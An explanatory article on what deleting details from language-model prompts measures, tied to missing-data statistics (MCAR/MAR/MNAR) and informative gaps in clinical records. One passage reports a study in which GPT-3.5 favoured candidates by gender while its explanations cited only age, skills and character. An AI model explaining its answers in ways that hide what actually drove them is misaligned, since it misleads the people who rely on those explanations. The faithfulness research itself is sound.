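# What deleting information from a prompt measures when absence itself is informative

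## What is prompt deletion meant to measure?

Prompt deletion tests what a language model's answer depends on. An evaluator gives the model a written prompt, and also gives it the same prompt with one piece of information removed. If the answers differ, the evaluator attributes the difference to the missing piece. Researchers also call this method ablation. They mostly apply it to vignettes, short descriptions of a patient or situation followed by a question, because these are easy to split into separate facts.

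Prompt deletion follows the logic of any controlled experiment, and in one respect language models are easier subjects than people. The same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, but a model can answer both versions of a prompt hundreds of times in separate sessions, with no memory carrying over between them. The hard part is saying exactly what differed between the two versions, especially when the difference is that something is missing.

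### Answers as distributions

A language model may give different answers to the same question. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a model as a family of conditional probability distributions, with one distribution P(*Y* | *x*) over possible outputs *Y* for each prompt *x*. Each run draws one output from the prompt's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the model behaves at least approximately like an ordinary function, returning the same output every time. When a question has only a few possible answers, the distribution is a short list of probabilities, such as 80% "admit" and 20% "send home". This list is the model's answer distribution for the prompt.

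Evaluators estimate a model's answer probabilities in two ways. The first is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, collected 50 responses to each version of each question because they wanted a method that works on commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot see. But an answer that the model gives 80% of the time will usually appear between 34 and 46 times in 50 runs, so sampling noise hides small shifts. The second is to read the probability the model assigns to each option letter, as Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) did in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*. This avoids sampling error, but it requires access to those probabilities and measures only the answer the model would give without writing out its reasoning first.

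The changed version of a prompt is a counterfactual prompt, which presents the case as it would have been if one detail had been different. Making the change is an intervention because the evaluator sets the detail by hand, instead of collecting cases that happen to differ in it and probably differ in many other ways. Beckers argues that to learn what the model would have answered, one simply runs it on the changed prompt, enough times to estimate the distribution of answers. Other researchers have proposed a more elaborate method that ties the model's random draws together across the two prompts, so that the counterfactual output stays close to the original one. This matters for someone asking about one particular reply. Over many runs, both methods give the same distribution of answers for the changed prompt, so the choice between them doesn't affect an experiment that compares distributions.

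A comparison of this kind always yields a number, but we should ask what that number measures. Statisticians call the target quantity the estimand. Training material from ICH, the international council that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, defines the term as "what is to be estimated". *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, a review of published trials, distinguishes the estimand (the question) from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting figure). The sole point of *What Is Your Estimand?* is that every quantitative study must be able to answer the question in its title.

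Researchers often run deletion experiments without specifying what they want to measure. Suppose a vignette mentions a positive test. An evaluator might want to know how the model's answer would differ if the test had been negative, or how it would differ if the model did not know the result. These are separate estimands, and running the model more times makes the estimate more precise without settling which of the two it measures.

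### Three ways to edit a prompt

An invented vignette about troponin illustrates the options. Damaged heart muscle releases this protein into the blood, so a high level suggests a heart attack.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours. His pulse is 96. His troponin is high. Should the doctor admit him or send him home? |
| Silent deletion | A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours. His pulse is 96. Should the doctor admit him or send him home? |
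| Explicit unknown | A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours. His pulse is 96. His troponin result is unknown. Should the doctor admit him or send him home? |
| Replacement | A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours. His pulse is 96. His troponin is normal. Should the doctor admit him or send him home? |

After silent deletion, a reader who has not seen the original prompt cannot tell that a sentence was cut. The explicit unknown withholds the same fact but marks it as missing. Replacement puts a different fact in its place.

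It is easy to confuse deletion with replacement, especially when the detail is itself a negative. Liao and colleagues point out that removing "no chest pain" from a case makes the finding unavailable and does not assert that the patient has chest pain. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of software that calculates risk scores from doctors' notes, labels findings as present, explicitly absent or unknown. Replacement switches a finding between present and absent, whereas deletion is meant to change it from either state to unknown.

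The difference between deleting a detail silently and stating that it is unknown gets less attention. Matton and colleagues had a second language model write their deletions, instructing it to edit the question so that the value of the detail "cannot be determined". Both kinds of edit satisfy that instruction, but the choice between them can change the result substantially. Liao and colleagues audited medical models for combinations of findings that moved the model's preferred diagnosis in a way their rules flagged as clinically doubtful. On 200 cases, they hid findings silently, then ran the same cases with a "not specified" statement in place of each hidden finding. The number of flagged combinations per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5. The models lacked the same clinical facts in both runs, so the drop must come from how the prompt presented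 the gap, whether through the meaning of "not specified" or through the mere presence of words where the other version had none.

### Measuring the change

An evaluator needs to measure how far apart the two answer distributions are. Suppose the model answers "admit" 80% of the time and "send home" 20% of the time for the original vignette, and 60% and 40% for the silently shortened one.

Total variation distance is the simpler of the two usual measures. Take the difference in probability for each answer, ignore the signs, add them up and halve the sum:

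$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20+0.20) = 0.20$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. A value of 0.20 means that a fifth of the probability has moved from one answer to another.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs each answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. With the changed prompt's distribution *Q* first and the original's distribution *P* second, and natural logarithms,

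$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

With the original prompt first, the KL divergence is about 0.092. Papers differ on the order. Matton and colleagues put the changed prompt first, whereas *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) puts the original first. KL divergence also has no upper limit. In Matton and colleagues' order, it is infinite if the model sometimes answers "send home" to the changed prompt but never to the original. This is a problem when the probabilities come from 50 samples, because a rare answer may be missing by chance. Matton and colleagues deal with small samples by fitting a statistical model that pools information across related questions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure of influence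 but replaces KL divergence with total variation distance, partly because it is simpler and partly because it stays between 0 and 1.

That measure of influence is Matton and colleagues' causal concept effect. A "concept" here is a piece of information in the question, such as the troponin result, which could have taken several values. Write *c* for the value it has in question *x*, and *x* with *c* → *c′* for the same question with another value *c′* put in. The effect of concept *C* is the KL divergence between the model's answers to the changed and the original question, averaged over the set 𝒞′ of all the alternative values:

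$$CE(x,C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose troponin could also have been borderline or normal, and the model outputs "admit" 70% of the time with a borderline result and 30% with a normal one. The divergences from the original are about 0.03 and 0.58, and the causal concept effect is their average, about 0.31.

Deletion does not quite fit this definition, because the formula averages over other values the finding might have had, and a deleted finding has no value. When researchers measure the effect by deletion alone, as Matton and colleagues did for their medical questions, they use the shortened prompt in place of all those alternatives. In the invented case, deletion gives an effect of 0.105, while averaging over real values gives 0.31. Neither figure is wrong, but they measure different things, even though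 both are called the troponin result's causal effect.

KL divergence and total variation distance also give the size of a change without its direction. If the shortened vignette had raised the model's probability of "admit" from 80% to 100%, the total variation distance would again be 0.20, and the KL divergence would still be positive, at 0.22. A reader who sees only the distance cannot tell whether deleting a high troponin made the model less likely to admit the patient, as expected, or more likely. This may not matter in a study of explanations, where the aim is to find out whether a detail affected the answer at all, and Matton and colleagues expect related details to push answers in different directions on different questions anyway. Where direction does matter, an evaluator can easily use a signed measure. With two possible answers, this can be the change in the probability of one of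 them, which is minus 20 percentage points in the original example. Yang and colleagues recommend a regression coefficient, and Liao and colleagues track a margin, the log-probability of one diagnosis minus that of its closest rival.

### Why evaluators delete

Much of this work began with a worry that models' explanations of their answers might not be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it names the things that influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, in 70. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. That experiment replaced details, but the same check works with deletion. A researcher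 can remove each detail in turn, measure how much the answers change, and compare that with how often the explanations mention the detail.

Bias audits also use both edits. MedPerturb, a benchmark of medical vignettes, includes one version of each case with the patient's gender swapped and another with every marker of gender removed. The second version looks like a baseline for what the model would advise if it weren't told the patient's gender. Yang and colleagues caution that an edit to a text is always a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the fact. Deleting "she" and "her" therefore rewords the case as well as hiding the patient's gender.

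In diagnosis, deletion is meant to show which findings a model's conclusion depends on, since a model can name the right disease based on the wrong evidence. Liao and colleagues took 500 structured cases, picked eight findings in each, and scored the candidate diagnoses under all 255 incomplete combinations of those findings as well as the full set. Deleting a finding takes no medical expertise, whereas replacing a clinical value requires judging what the new value would imply. Matton and colleagues only deleted information for this reason, giving the example of a heart-function measurement that goes from 30 to 35, where it is hard to tell whether the change means anything.

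Luo and colleagues go further and use deletion as a repair. They remove every detail that the model's explanation did not mention and ask the question again, reasoning that a detail absent from the prompt cannot influence the answer. They first tested this on exam-style questions with an added remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". The argument is sound there, because removing the remark leaves an ordinary exam question, and no reader would wonder why it contains no hint.

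Hospitals routinely test troponin in patients with chest pain, so a reader may notice when a vignette doesn't mention it. Perhaps the doctor saw too little risk to order the test, or the result was normal and the writer left it out. *Unknown is not normal* counts it as an error when software silently treats missing findings as absent, but a human reader who makes that inference is not always being careless. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that removing one detail can change what the remaining text means, which is a limitation of their method. If a language model reads the shortened vignette this way, its move from 80% "admit" to 60% has two possible causes. The model no longer has the high troponin result, and it may also have taken the omission as a sign that troponin was never high.

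## When does a missing value carry information?

Statisticians encountered this problem in tables of data long before it arose with prompts. A hospital dataset has a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and many of its cells are empty. An analyst may treat an empty cell as a number that happens to be unavailable, or may ask why nobody filled it in. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reason a value is missing.

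### How values go missing

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values in a dataset are recorded. It gives each value some probability of being missing, which may depend on the other data in the dataset or on the value itself.

Imagine 100 patients with chest pain. All of them have an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which is abnormal in 40 and normal in 60. Each also has a troponin level, high or normal, which may or may not reach the record. It is high in 20 of the 40 patients with an abnormal ECG and in 12 of the other 60, so 32% of all the patients have a high level. Write *X* for the troponin level, *Z* for the ECG, and *M* for the missingness indicator, which is 1 when the troponin level is missing and 0 when it is recorded. (Some papers code *M* the other way round.)

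| What reaches the record | Abnormal ECG: high / normal / missing | Normal ECG: high / normal / missing | High, as a share of recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 / 20 / 0 | 12 / 48 / 0 | 32% |
| MCAR | 10 / 10 / 20 | 6 / 24 / 30 | 32% |
| MAR | 15 / 15 / 10 | 3 / 12 / 45 | 40% |
| MNAR | 20 / 5 / 15 | 12 / 12 / 36 | 65% |

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the probability of a gap is the same for everyone:

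$$P(M=1\mid X,Z)=P(M=1)$$

Suppose the laboratory's analyser breaks down and loses half the samples. The 50 surviving results are a fair sample of the 100, and 32% of them are high. Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data gives a similar example of a weighing scale with a flat battery in *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, and adds that real data are seldom missing so conveniently.

Data are missing at random (MAR) when the probability of a gap may depend on the values in the record but, given those, not on the missing value:

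$$P(M=1\mid X,Z)=P(M=1\mid Z)$$

The name "missing at random" misleads many people, because the gaps can follow a strict rule. Suppose doctors order troponin for three quarters of the patients with an abnormal ECG and a quarter of the rest, and nothing else affects the choice. Then 40% of the recorded results are high, which overstates the rate among all patients. Within each ECG group, however, the recorded proportions are correct, at one half for patients with an abnormal ECG and one fifth for the rest. Weighting these by group size gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, the correct rate for all patients.

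Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. Suppose the laboratory tests everyone, but staff enter every high result and only one in four normal results. Among recorded results, 65% are high. Weighting by ECG group barely helps, giving 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, because high results are overrepresented within each group too.

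### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Rubin's main result is about estimating a property of a population, such as the proportion of patients with high troponin. The missingness mechanism is ignorable if an analyst gets the same answer with or without modeling why values are missing.

The argument uses the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under each possible setting of the unknown quantities. Let θ stand for the unknowns that describe the patients and φ for those that describe the recording. For a patient with missing values, the likelihood adds up every value that might fill the gap:

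$$L(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{x_{mis}} f(x_{obs},x_{mis}\mid\theta)\;g(m\mid x_{obs},x_{mis},\phi)$$

Here *f* describes the patients and *g* the mechanism. Under MAR, *g* does not change with the missing value, so it comes out of the sum:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=g(m\mid x_{obs},\phi)\;f(x_{obs}\mid\theta)$$

The first factor does not contain θ, so an analyst who wants only θ can drop it if the two sets of unknowns are "distinct". They are distinct if learning how the hospital records tests would not narrow down the possible values of θ.

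Let *q* be the probability that a patient in the table with an abnormal ECG has high troponin. In the MAR version, the probability of a gap in this group is *q* × ¼ + (1 − *q*) × ¼, which equals ¼ whatever the value of *q*. The gaps therefore carry no information about *q*, and the best estimate uses only the recorded results, 15 high out of 30, or 0.5. In the MNAR version, a high result is never missing and a normal one is missing three times in four, so the probability of a gap is *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × ¾. This is larger when *q* is smaller, so every gap is evidence for a lower *q*. An analyst who knows the mechanism counts the 15 gaps as normal results and estimates *q* as 20 out of 40, or 0.5, while one who ignores it uses only the recorded results and gets 20 out of 25, or 0.8.

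An analysis still has to account for missing values when the mechanism that produced them is ignorable. The naive 40% in the MAR row is wrong because it leaves out the ECGs of the patients whose troponin is missing, which a proper likelihood analysis has to use. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, warn that practitioners may take "ignorability" as a broad licence to forget that data are missing.

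Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had been using Rubin's terms to mean different things. Rubin's 1976 paper does not mention MCAR, and its definition of MAR applies only to the gaps and recorded values that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every dataset the process could have produced. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over a dataset with no missing values, produced by a process in which the chance of recording a value depended on the value itself. Heitjan called the data MAR because there were no missing values for the gaps to depend on. Diggle said they were not MAR because the process could have produced gaps that depended on the missing values. Rubin's narrower condition is enough for analysts who reason only from the data in hand, including Bayesians whose prior beliefs about θ and φ are independent. Seaman and colleagues show that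 the broader condition, again with θ and φ distinct, also supports the usual claims about how a likelihood method would perform over repeated samples.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

In general, it is impossible to test whether a dataset is MAR or MNAR, and the table shows why.

Suppose an analyst has only the bottom row, which shows 20 high, 5 normal and 15 missing troponin results for the 40 patients with an abnormal ECG, and 12 high, 12 normal and 36 missing for the other 60. In the story above, all 51 missing results were normal and staff did not enter them. Another hospital could produce the same record if its doctors chose whom to test by ECG alone, and tested 25 of the 40 patients and 24 of the 60. Within each ECG group, untested patients would then have high troponin at the same rate as tested ones, so 12 of the 15 missing results and 18 of the 36 would have been high.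 Despite the identical records, the true proportion of patients with high troponin is 32% at the first hospital and 62% at the second.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. They split the MNAR model into three parts, which describe how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the recorded values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the recorded values and the pattern. The data bear only on the first two parts, and the third rests entirely on the analyst's assumptions. Replacing the third part with one in which the missing values, given the recorded values, follow the same distribution whatever the pattern of gaps makes the model MAR. This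 changes only what the model predicts for the gaps. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that published tests of MAR against MNAR therefore depend on the particular MNAR model chosen as the alternative. Data from more patients would not help unless someone found out what some of the missing values were.

Analysts therefore run sensitivity analyses, repeating the calculation under several assumptions about the missing values and reporting how much the answer changes. For the bottom row of the table, the answer is 32% if every missing value is normal and 83% if every one is high. That range doesn't understate the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be very useful, so analysts usually narrow it by deciding which assumptions are plausible.

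In *3.8 Nonignorable missing data*, Van Buuren imagines a population with a mean systolic blood pressure of 150 mmHg, where the chance of recording a reading rises from 65% at a pressure of 100 to 100% at a pressure of 200. About 12% of readings are then missing. The mean is 151.6 among the recorded readings and 138.6 among the missing ones, a difference of 13. An analyst who has filled in the missing values assuming MAR can lower them by 5, 10 or 15 mmHg and check whether the conclusion changes. Van Buuren describes a 15-point shift as extreme and 20 as too extreme to consider, since nearly all the missing readings would have to come from the lowest pressures. The US National Research Council recommended in 2010 that such checks be a "mandatory component of reporting" for clinical trials. Van Buuren broadly agrees but prefers a careful MAR analysis to a sensitivity analysis based on implausible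 scenarios.

### Gaps that help with prediction

So far the aim has been to estimate facts about a population. A doctor, or a language model reading a vignette, usually has to predict something about one patient. A gap in that patient's record may then be useful evidence, whether or not the missingness mechanism is ignorable for estimation.

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, a study of language models that predict deaths in intensive care, give a formal definition. Missingness is informative when the indicator *M* and the outcome *Y* are not independent given the observed values:

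$$M \not\perp Y \mid X_{obs}$$

A missing value carries information when knowing that it is missing changes the prediction you would make from the recorded values alone.

Suppose that 60% of patients with high troponin are having a heart attack, compared with 10% of those with normal troponin, whatever their ECG shows. A patient has an abnormal ECG and no troponin result in the record. Half of all patients with an abnormal ECG have high troponin, so the ECG alone implies a risk of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. In the MAR hospital, doctors order the test based on the ECG, so patients with abnormal ECGs have the same mix of troponin levels whether or not they were tested, and the risk stays at 35%. In the MNAR hospital, staff leave out normal results, so a missing result means that troponin was normal and the risk is 10%. The patient's record is the same in both hospitals, so the correct prediction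 depends on why the result is missing.

How much a missing value reveals also depends on what else the reader can see. In the MAR hospital, a missing troponin result adds no information once the ECG is known. But a reader who cannot see the ECG can infer from the missing result that the ECG was probably normal, because 45 of the 55 patients without a troponin result had a normal ECG.

Informative missingness and MNAR may not be equivalent, though some papers treat them as if they were. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) use the terms interchangeably in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR (electronic health records) in clinical prediction models*. Kobayashi and colleagues state a theorem that the two are equivalent, assuming that only the measured features *X* and some unmeasured factors *U* determine the outcome. However, their proof shows only that missingness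 is uninformative under MAR, given that assumption.

It has two steps. They take MAR to mean that recording depends only on the observed features. By Bayes' rule, learning which values are missing then reveals nothing new about the missing values or the unmeasured factors:

$$p(X_{mis},U\mid X_{obs},M)=\frac{p(M\mid X_{obs},X_{mis},U)\,p(X_{mis},U\mid X_{obs})}{p(M\mid X_{obs})}=p(X_{mis},U\mid X_{obs})$$

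The second step obtains the prediction by averaging over everything unknown:

$$p(Y\mid X_{obs},M)=\iint p(Y\mid X_{obs},X_{mis},U)\;p(X_{mis},U\mid X_{obs},M)\,dX_{mis}\,dU=p(Y\mid X_{obs})$$

*M* does not appear in the first factor inside the integral because of the assumption about what determines *Y*. The first step removes *M* from the second factor, so the prediction is the same with or without it.

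Data can be MNAR even when a gap is uninformative about the outcome being predicted. In the MNAR hospital, a missing troponin level means the level was normal, but this does not help anyone predict whether the patient is left-handed. A gap can help only if the missing value, or whatever else caused the gap, is related to what the reader wants to predict.

Data can also be MAR while the gap is informative, once the dataset includes the outcome and recording depends on it. Take the 40 patients with an abnormal ECG and suppose that 20 of them return to hospital within a month. Auditors later search the paper files for troponin results. They recover them for 18 of the 20 who returned and 6 of the 20 who did not, without regard to what the results were. Readmission is a column in the dataset, so the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data:

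$$P(M=1\mid X,Z,Y)=P(M=1\mid Y)$$

This satisfies Rubin's condition for data to be missing at random (MAR), so an analyst who includes the readmission column can estimate the troponin distribution without modelling the audit. Even though the data are MAR, a missing troponin result is strong evidence about readmission for someone who can't see that column. Only 2 of the 16 patients with no result returned, or 12.5%, compared with 50% of the whole group.

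This does not contradict the proof, because Kobayashi and colleagues' definition of MAR does not allow recording to depend on the outcome. Whether data are MAR depends on which columns the analyst counts as part of the dataset. The audit's gaps would not help forecast readmissions, since they appear only afterwards, but the same structure can arise in advance. A doctor might test mainly the patients who look frail, and frail patients are readmitted more often. If frailty is unrelated to troponin among patients with the same ECG and outcome, the data are still MAR, and the gap is already useful for forecasting on the day of discharge.

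### Filling the gap or marking it

Prediction models need some way to handle empty cells, and the two main approaches treat the evidence in a gap very differently.

Imputation fills each gap with an estimated value. The simplest version uses the column's average or most common value, while regression imputation predicts the value from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with plausible random draws and combines the results, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. The missing-indicator method fills the gap with a fixed value and adds a column recording whether the value was missing, so the model can use missingness itself as a predictor.

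For the patient with an abnormal ECG in the MNAR hospital, standard imputation treats the missing troponin result as probably high, because 80% of patients with abnormal ECGs and recorded troponin have high results. The predicted risk is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. A model with a missingness indicator learns from earlier patients with the same missing result that their risk is 10%, which is correct. The ECG alone implies a risk of 35%, so imputation moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

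Differences in real data are usually much smaller. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, used Belgian hospital records on 30,862 periods when patients had a catheter in a large vein. They predicted each patient's risk of a catheter-related bloodstream infection over the next seven days and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops an infection above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On its best day after catheter placement, the missing-indicator method averaged 0.782, against 0.776 for filling in the median or most common value and 0.768 for regression imputation. It also had the best overall accuracy at every point they reported. Combining indicators with more elaborate imputation raised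 the peak only to 0.783.

The ordering makes sense if hospital staff skip tests that they expect to be normal. Regression imputation makes an untested patient look like a tested one with similar data, which removes any information in the decision not to test. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they predicted sudden deterioration among more than 100,000 hospital patients in North Carolina. The imputation method that assumed MAR did worst with all three types of model they tried. With their best model, a neural network that tracks patients over time, the best methods kept "unknown" as its own category or learned a separate representation for missing values. With their two simpler models, the best approach was to carry forward the patient's last result and, where there was none, to fill in a normal value, which is what staff presumably expected the test to show.

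A model that uses a missingness indicator relies on a hospital's recording habits, a weakness that imputation largely avoids. Gao and colleagues caution that such habits change over time and that a model may not transfer when they do. If the invented MNAR hospital began ordering troponin based on the ECG alone, as the MAR hospital does, a patient with an abnormal ECG and no troponin result would have a 35% risk of a heart attack, but the old model would still estimate it at 10%.

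## What does an absent test or symptom tell a clinician?

The hospitals in the troponin example followed simple, invented rules about whose results reached the record. Real doctors order tests partly because they are worried about a patient, so the tests in a record reflect their judgement even before anyone looks at the results. Researchers call this informative presence. A missing test can also be evidence, at least for a reader who knows how doctors decide whom to test.

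### The order and the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for this evidence in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. They examined all 272 non-HIV laboratory tests that had numeric results and that doctors ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year. The outcome was whether the records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

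In their first experiment, the researchers ignored the test results. For each test, they predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race, and from whether the patient had had the test. Whether the test was ordered was a significant predictor for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even with a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who did not. Measurements of gases in the blood had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests and the PSA test for prostate cancer, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

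The second experiment compared how well a test's result and the timing of its order predicted survival. One model used the value and any "high" or "low" flag from the laboratory. The other used the hour, the day of the week and, for patients who had the same test twice, the time between the two. Agniel and colleagues built two-test models for 210 tests. For 36 of these tests, neither kind of information improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174.

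The hour of a white blood cell test can indicate how sick a patient is, apart from the result. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count were alive three years later. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, only 85.4% survived that long. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a sign that someone was worried about the patient. Whether the patient was an inpatient explained only part of this pattern.

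The 68% figure is easy to overinterpret because it depends on patients with two tests, for whom the interval between tests was often the best single predictor. In the models that used one test, Agniel and colleagues found that the test's value was the best single predictor for 106 tests and its hour for 104. For troponin, the result predicted survival better than the timing did. The second experiment also compares tested patients with one another, so only the first bears directly on what a missing test means. The models were also simple by design, using only age, sex and race besides the test data. The hour of a blood test would improve their predictions more than those of a doctor who already knows the patient's diagnoses and medicines.

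### How much a gap adds to a prediction

A cleaner experiment tells a model whether doctors ordered tests and withholds what the tests showed. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, did this with an early-warning score, software that estimates a ward patient's risk of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within six hours. They built two experimental versions. One used the patient's age and five vital signs, and the other added a single yes-or-no entry for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests. The AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.849, which means that the extra entry corrected the ranking in a net 18 of every 1,000 pairs of a patient who deteriorated and one who did not. That is a modest gain, but it came from one bit of information and no test results. (Several of the authors work for the company that makes the score.)

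Whether a patient was given a particular test can be much more informative. The study covered 6,039 admissions to a Korean hospital, 217 of which ended in one of these events. Lactate, a marker of shock, was missing in 7% of those 217 and in more than 80% of the others. So at least 14% of the patients with a lactate result deteriorated, compared with fewer than 0.4% of those without one. Some doctors probably ordered the test because the patient was already getting worse, so this difference overstates how well a missing result early in a stay would predict whether the patient later deteriorates.

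The same problem affects a study of infections after surgery. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025) analysed 64,978 operations at a hospital in Bern, about a fifth of which led to a bacterial infection. Adjusting for what was known about the patients and their operations beforehand, they examined whether doctors were more likely to order certain tests for patients who developed infections. The association was strongest for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, and the odds ratio for ordering it was 6.06 by the seventh day after surgery.

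An odds ratio compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors ordered CRP on day 7 for 30% of the patients without infections. The odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 6.06 gives odds of 2.6, which means they ordered the test for 72% of otherwise similar patients with infections. By day 7 doctors had presumably diagnosed some of these infections and were using CRP to follow them. The association was already present on the day of surgery, but it was weaker then and grew steadily. Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues took it as evidence that the data were MNAR, but it directly shows only that the gaps were informative about infection.

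A missing test should be more informative when doctors have more freedom to choose which tests to order, because a test that everybody gets reveals nothing about the doctor's opinion of the patient. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, tested this idea on 32,618 intensive-care patients in Boston, using 36 common laboratory tests. A model given only which tests were missing predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of up to 0.68. They then used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors from the test results and the missingness indicators together. Indicators made up over 40% of the selected predictors on the first day and over 60% on the third. They attribute this increase to staff running much the same tests on everyone on the first day, but choosing tests by the third according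 to what each patient seems to need.

### Missing can mean normal or abnormal

In most of these studies a missing test was a good sign, but the 22 check-up tests in Boston are a warning against making that a rule. There are also two inferences to keep apart. A gap may suggest how the patient will fare, and it may suggest what the test would have shown. Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, wrote a guide to the second inference, drawing on their experience at a hospital laboratory in Utrecht. These are some of their examples:

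| Why staff do or do not run the test | Example | What a missing result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has no sign of the disease | No fever, so no CRP | Normal |
| The disease is already obvious | Visible shingles, so no antibody test | Abnormal |
| The test would confirm a diagnosis | Haemoglobin for anaemia | Normal or abnormal |
| The laboratory runs it only after another abnormal result | Free T4, a thyroid hormone, after an abnormal TSH | Normal, if TSH is on record |
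| The laboratory always runs two tests together | Haemoglobin and haematocrit | The measurement may have failed |

Their full table lists twelve reasons for a missing value that originate with the doctor. Nine suggest a normal result, two could mean either, and only the shingles case suggests an abnormal one. It is therefore reasonable to guess at first that a missing value is normal, but these are illustrations from experts, without counts of how often each reason applies. The shingles exception is also important. The doctor skips the antibody test because the rash is enough for a diagnosis. Seeing the rash in the record makes the reason for the gap clear, but a reader who sees only the list of blood tests may conclude that the patient is well.

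Some test results are missing for reasons unrelated to the patient. Overmars and colleagues note that a lack of results overnight may mean only that the laboratory was closed. They advise against carelessly filling in missing laboratory values and suggest that researchers ask the people who produced the data why the values are missing.

### Recorded as absent, or never mentioned

Doctors also record pertinent negatives, which are findings whose absence helps settle the diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) borrows this idea to explain the outputs of neural networks. It gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The first three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of the other two makes flu more likely.

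That reasoning works only if someone checked. "No chills" in a doctor's notes records an observation, while notes that don't mention chills may describe a patient who had them but wasn't asked. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls these a "strong no" and a "weak no". Structured (coded) records rarely show that someone looked for a disease and didn't find it. A researcher who counts every patient without a diabetes code as free of diabetes therefore mixes people who tested negative with people who were never tested.

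Free-text notes have a related bias. *What is important to the GP in recognizing acute appendicitis in children*, a study based on a panel of experts, reports that family doctors are more likely to record positive findings than negative ones. It rejects the legal maxim that if something is not documented, it did not happen. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, an audit of a hospital ward, covered 79 patients with no recorded history of drug allergy. The drug charts stated that there was no known allergy for 78 of them, but the clinical notes did so for only 19. Most of these patients therefore had an explicit negative on the chart that was missing from the notes.

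Designers of medical software have to decide whether to treat a missing result as weak evidence that the patient is normal. *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support* describes a program for assessing children whose sight problems originate in the brain. The program stores documented normal findings separately and draws no conclusion from an examination with no recorded result. The Korean early-warning score instead fills a gap with a normal value when the patient has no earlier result. This makes use of any information in the gap, which the first program discards, but it can be wrong when a test was skipped for some reason other than the clinician expecting a normal result.

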